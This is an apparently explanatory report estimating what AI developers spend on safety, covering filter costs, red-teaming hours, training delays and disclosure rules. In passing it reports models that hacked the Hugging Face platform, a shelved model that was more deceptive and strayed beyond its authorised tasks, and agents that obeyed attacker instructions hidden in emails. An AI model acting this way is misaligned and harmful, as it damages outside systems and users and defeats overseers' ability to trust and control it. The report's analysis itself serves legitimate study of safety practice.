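| System | Computing, older system = 100 | Implied addition to Claude's running cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
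| Older filters on questions and answers | 100 | 23.7% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 35.6% | 8.9 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 27.8 | 6.6% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 0.8% | 5.1 |

The 0.8% is approximate, because the older system in this comparison was not identical to the one that added 23.7%, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a larger model. Anthropic spent about $3 billion on serving paying and free users in the first half of 2026. Adding 23.7% to that would cost about $700 million, and adding 0.8% about $25 million. Either figure would cover only the filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a developer also has to look for fraud, hacking and stolen accounts.

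The newest of these four systems costs the least and is the hardest to break, so a developer that spends less on filters than its rival isn't necessarily less safe. It may simply have better engineers.

Filters can also reduce revenue, and that loss never appears as spending. The newest system refuses about one request in 2,000, some of them presumably harmless, and a customer who gets too many refusals may switch to a competitor.

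### Tests, evaluators and public institutes

Pre-release testing is cheap compared with training. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the newest filter system, in about 198,000 attempts. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time cost about $174,000. Including these, people made nearly 1.7 million attempts against the four systems, which at the same pace would take about 14,800 hours and cost $1.5 million. These estimates exclude prizes for successful attacks, the computing needed to answer each attempt, and pay for the staff who run the programme.

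Automatic tests can be cheaper still. In 2025, a Princeton-led group ran AI agents 21,730 times, on nine models and nine sets of tasks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. Those tests measured ability rather than safety, but safety tests incur costs in the same way. The cost grows with the length of each task, so a test in which an agent works for many hours can cost hundreds of times as much per run.

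Some testing costs the developer almost nothing because someone else pays. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American governments' AI safety and security institutes, and the non-profit FAR.AI, for attacking versions of their filters. Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of around £66 million a year, and its forerunner started in 2023 with £100 million. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. These budgets also cover research, grants and work on other developers' models. If the British institute spent a tenth of its budget testing one company's models, that company's accounts would leave out about £6.6 million of work, much as they leave out salaries paid by universities.

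Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations permanently in the company, with about the same access as its own risk assessors. Supporting them will take staff time and computing, no matter who pays their wages. If the evaluators accept no fee, to protect their independence, the cost will be spread across teams that have other work, and the company may never add it up.

### The cost of delay

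A developer that postpones a model for safety reasons may lose revenue, but no money leaves the company. The lost revenue is an opportunity cost, the value of what the developer gives up by waiting. It should stay separate from safety spending because estimating it requires guessing what would have happened without the delay.

Anthropic delayed the pre-training of a new base model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The prospectus warns that such delays could slow revenue growth and help competitors, but no account shows how much this delay cost.

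Anthropic's revenue can be used to estimate a rough ceiling on what the delay cost the company. Zvi gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, or an average of $5.6 billion a month and growth of about 13% a month. If the delay had set all of that growth back by one month, Anthropic would have earned about $650 million less each month until it caught up. The company kept about 66 cents of each dollar after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing, so the loss before other costs would be about $430 million a month. The true loss was probably much smaller, because Anthropic kept improving and selling its existing models during the delay.

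Anthropic may even have gained from the delay in the short run. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, demand exceeds the company's computing capacity, so chips that weren't training the new model could be used to serve customers or run experiments. Anthropic pays for most of its capacity as it becomes available, however it is used, so the computing bill would be much the same with or without the delay.

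Fortune reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, one of its two delays in 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) also mentions the pause. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computing for the year, so leaving a tenth of that capacity idle for two weeks would waste about $190 million. OpenAI hasn't said how much, if any, it left idle.

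In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did poorly in safety evaluations. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported the poor results without naming the model, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. The accounts for 2026 will include the cost of training it as ordinary research, alongside runs that failed for technical reasons. Part of the loss came from a defective product rather than from caution, since customers would also have disliked a model that deceived them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, which limited the lost sales and may have reused some of the work.

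If developers could count such losses as safety spending, they could report almost any total. At the ceiling of $650 million a month, the loss from a one-month delay would exceed the $356 million estimated for half a year of safety computing at Anthropic, and the company alone would choose the assumptions behind the loss estimate.

The Indian Express (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later banned for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so quicker enforcement would reduce its revenue. The lost revenue would not be safety spending, and some of it would have little to do with safety, since a customer can break commercial terms without doing anything dangerous.

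## Estimating safety spending at developers that do not report it

Anthropic has published the share of its research computing that went to safety in one week, but the Chinese developers and xAI do not appear to have published a similar figure. Outsiders have to estimate these developers' safety spending from evidence such as papers, test results and staff numbers. Much of this evidence shows that some safety work took place, so it can support a lower bound on spending. Hardly any of it supports an upper bound, because a developer can do safety work without disclosing it.

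### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | Bound it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Named authors of safety papers | Lower | The authors spent time on the work, but unpublished work leaves no trace |
| Staff numbers that a developer gives in a survey | Lower, if the answer is honest | The number usually covers one team and leaves out safety work done elsewhere |
| Published test results and system cards (documents on a model's tests and risks) | Lower, usually small | Someone ran the tests, though a government or university may have paid |
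| Job advertisements | Neither | A post can stay empty, and one advertisement can fill ten posts |
| Safety frameworks | Neither | A promise costs little to write and may never lead to spending |
| Evaluations by outsiders | Neither | They measure the model, not the developer's effort |
| Audited accounts | Upper | Safety spending can't exceed the total costs that contain it |

Epoch AI archives job advertisements daily, but only for Anthropic and OpenAI, so an analyst may also be unable to find last year's advertisements from DeepSeek.

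Anthropic provides a test of how much safety spending a count of papers misses. It published eight papers on extreme risks from AI in the first five months of 2026. If each took three person-years at $690,000 a year, the top of the pay range used earlier, the eight papers cost about $17 million in staff time. The previous section estimated that Anthropic spent roughly $356 million on safety computing alone in the first half of the year. The paper count therefore supports a lower bound, but it is too low by a factor of 20 or more.

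### The record of Chinese developers and xAI

The count of Anthropic's papers comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine developers for the index, using evidence up to June 2026. The table shows the results for Anthropic and the five developers with the lowest grades.

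| Developer | Overall grade | Papers on extreme risks, January 2023 to May 2026 | Answered the institute's survey | Published a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 46 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 4 | No | No |
| xAI | F | 0 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | No | No |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0 | No | No |

These grades are a poor guide to spending. xAI has published a framework, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Z.ai has no published framework but reports a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff. On safety frameworks alone, xAI gets the better grade, even though a few people might write a framework in a few weeks, while ten engineers cost a company well over $1 million a year.

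Developers also lose credit on the index for not answering its survey, because answering is one of the 37 indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four that did not respond as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They also lost credit for any safety work that only the survey would have revealed.

DeepSeek certainly did some safety work that the paper count misses. Guo and colleagues, describing how DeepSeek trained R1, report using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe to teach the model what to avoid. If people labelled the answers at an assumed $1 each, the labelling cost about $106,000. That is a lower bound on DeepSeek's safety spending, and it is tiny next to the hundreds of millions of dollars that the company probably spends on development.

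Other evidence on DeepSeek is unflattering but does not measure spending. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that AI agents using DeepSeek's models were far more likely than those using the best American ones to obey an attacker's instructions hidden in an email or document. China Daily mentions voluntary safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from a later round. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them.

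Alibaba's four papers might have taken one person-year each. At $210,000 a year, that is $840,000 over more than three years, or less if university co-authors did part of the work. Most of Alibaba's safety spending probably goes to work other than these papers. The Future of Life Institute describes two teams, one for Alibaba's Qwen models and one that handles security for the whole Alibaba group. The group's security staff also protect shops and payments, so only part of their pay counts as spending on Qwen.

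The index does not cover MiniMax or Moonshot. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 415 full-time staff and water consumption of 960.64 tonnes for the year. It describes safety procedures, including reviews before each product's release and continuous monitoring afterwards, but does not report their cost.

There is even less evidence for estimating Moonshot's safety spending. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, higher than any earlier open-weight model. This result gives Moonshot a stronger reason to spend money on safeguards, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot does so.

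xAI is as hard to assess as DeepSeek, and its size makes the uncertainty larger. By Epoch AI's estimate, the company had the equivalent of at least 551,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. A thousandth of that fleet would be worth about $10 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. xAI could therefore spend more on safety computing than a small Chinese developer spends on safety altogether, and nothing in its publications would show it. It could equally spend almost nothing.

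### A range for Z.ai

Z.ai is the only one of these developers for which outsiders have both detailed accounts and a count of its safety staff. In the first half of 2025 it spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute, out of total expenses of $312 million. The table is based on guesses that safety took 2% to 10% of the staff spending and 1% to 5% of the research compute spending.

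| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $1.4 million (2%) | $7.2 million (10%) |
| Research compute | $1.8 million (1%) | $9.2 million (5%) |
| Total | $3.3 million | $16.4 million |
| Share of all expenses | 1.0% | 5.2% |

The assumed staff share can be replaced with an observed one. Z.ai's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) counts 937 employees at the end of 2025. Ten safety staff would be 1.1% of them, just over half the assumed minimum, and at average pay they would have cost $0.8 million in the half-year. Z.ai reported its safety team in 2026, but the costs are from early 2025, when the team may have been smaller.

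Z.ai's answer of "more than ten" probably means fewer than 30, because a company filling in a safety survey has a strong incentive to give the highest figure it honestly can. Twenty people would be 2.1% of staff. The assumed maximum of 10% would be 94 people, which is far too many for the Safety Center alone but possible if the count includes annotators, content reviewers and security engineers who spend part of their time preventing misuse.

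There is no data on the share of Z.ai's computing that goes to safety. The only recent figure from any developer is Anthropic's 6%, which is above the assumed maximum. If Z.ai matched that share, it spent $11 million on safety computing. Z.ai told the institute that its team works on immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). This work needs much less computing than Anthropic's experiments on large models, so 6% is probably far too high for Z.ai.

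Another way to estimate the computing is to assume that safety staff use as much per person as other researchers. GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025), citing Z.ai's prospectus, reports that 74% of the company's personnel work in research and development, or about 690 of the 937. Ten safety staff are 1.4% of that group, and 1.4% of the research compute is $2.6 million. Adding their pay gives $3.4 million, close to the low end of the table.

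The range is wider if one uses only what has been observed. The low end falls to $0.8 million, for ten people who use no computing. The high end rises to about $18 million, based on Anthropic's share of computing and the assumed 10% of staff. This range is 0.2% to 6% of expenses. Z.ai's spending in this half-year was probably in the lower part of the range, near $3 million, but the only evidence for that is one survey answer.

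Filters on customers' traffic would add a little. Z.ai spent $9 million running its models for customers in those six months. Anthropic's filters added between 0.8% and 23.7% to its running costs, depending on the version, and the same percentages would add between $0.1 million and $2 million at Z.ai.

The computing share matters more than the staff share because it accounts for $7.3 million of the $13 million gap between the low and high totals. The safety team's GPU-hours would therefore be the most useful single figure to get from Z.ai.

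Applying the same assumed shares to the middle estimates of DeepSeek's staff and research compute for the year to March 2026 gives safety spending of $5 million to $23 million. DeepSeek has published nothing that supports even the low shares, so this range depends more on the assumptions than on evidence about DeepSeek.

### Where the inferences go wrong

A developer that publishes nothing may still have a safety team. It may think its methods would help attackers or competitors, or it may not bother to write papers. Comparing disclosures from year to year can mislead for the same reason. Fudan University reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40. An analyst who counted disclosures would conclude that safety work had shrunk, even though part of the drop came from greater secrecy.

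A lack of safety papers is still evidence of low spending, though weak. Researchers like to publish, and safety papers help a company recruit and reassure regulators. If Z.ai or xAI had 100 people studying how models deceive their testers, some of them would probably have published something in three and a half years. The institute's counts of zero papers therefore make a large research programme at either company unlikely, but they are almost no evidence against a team that builds filters.

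Poor test results are even weaker evidence of safety spending. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. CAISI ran a downloaded copy on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai uses in its own service, while it tested the American models with their filters on. This comparison is fair for judging the risk of criminals running GLM-5.2 themselves, but it leaves out what may be Z.ai's main safety expense.

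Good test results can also be a misleading guide to safety spending. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested, and none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. Z.ai may have paid for that robustness. But American agencies accuse Z.ai of training on the outputs of Claude and GPT models, and a model trained on another's answers can also acquire its tendency to refuse or respond cautiously. If that happened here, Anthropic and OpenAI paid for part of the result.

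A Chinese developer can also benefit from safety work at a state laboratory. AI Frontiers reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory also published the results of its own risk evaluations. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the national working group on AI safety standards, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. If DeepSeek uses the laboratory's tests, it saves the cost of writing its own, but the laboratory's spending doesn't count as DeepSeek's.

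Public institutions may account for most of China's published safety research. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over six months, or about 90 in all. The Future of Life Institute found one paper in all of 2024 from the three Chinese companies it graded. The two counts use different definitions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little had been publicly reported about it.

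Chinese state-backed bodies also test models. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes how companies can register for safety assessments by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. AI Safety in China reports that a state-affiliated think tank found most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. This finding agrees with CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and comes from an institution with no incentive to embarrass Chinese companies, but it doesn't show how much developers spend on safety.

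Some published safety work may be for show. At the low figure used above, Alibaba's four papers cost about $840,000, a small amount for a company of its size to spend on publicity. The lower bound still holds, because work done for show also costs money. But the published work can't be assumed to be a fair sample of the rest, since a company that publishes all its safety work and one that publishes a hundredth of it can have identical lists of papers.

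Spending is also hard to estimate from plans and promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai answered that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing so fast. Writing such a plan could have taken one person a month or a whole team a year.

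### What disclosure rules would reveal

Several new rules will force developers to disclose more about safety, but mostly about procedures. Reuters reported that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The six include no Chinese companies, but they do include SpaceX, which owns xAI, so the accord should at least show whether xAI has a safety team. The announced terms cover teams, auditors and internal controls, but not budgets. An auditor of controls checks that a company has procedures and follows them, and a cheap procedure can pass as easily as an expensive one.

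American state laws also concern procedures. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028. None of these laws requires a figure for safety spending. Their main duties also apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which excludes most of the developers discussed here. DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax were well below that threshold at their latest reported revenue rates. xAI probably exceeds it, since it belongs to SpaceX.

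The European Union's rules come closest to covering safety spending. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as xAI has, promise to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money and computing. They report to the EU's AI Office, which could ask them what they count as enough, but they don't have to publish an amount.

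EU law also requires developers to document how much computation they used for training. These records would help officials check the training costs in earlier sections, but they don't separate safety experiments from other computation. The strictest duties are presumed to apply above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in pre-training, so whether it passes the threshold depends on how much computation its post-training used, which DeepSeek has not quantified.

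China requires developers to file more about safety than most countries do before they offer a chatbot to the public, including a security assessment. The technical standard for the assessment requires a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and the bank of test questions described earlier. Z.ai reports a list of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. The standard also requires enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, but sets no number. Regulators publish the names of approved services but not the assessments, which would in any case leave out research on unreleased models. China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI safety but creates no new binding duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China.

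Stock exchanges already make companies publish figures on matters other than profit. Z.ai's environmental and social report follows the Hong Kong exchange's code, so it gives the company's electricity use, staff turnover and carbon emissions. It also reports spending of 13.47 million yuan (about $2 million) on voluntary public welfare activities in 2025. The code does not cover AI safety spending, and the report's table of indicators does not include it.
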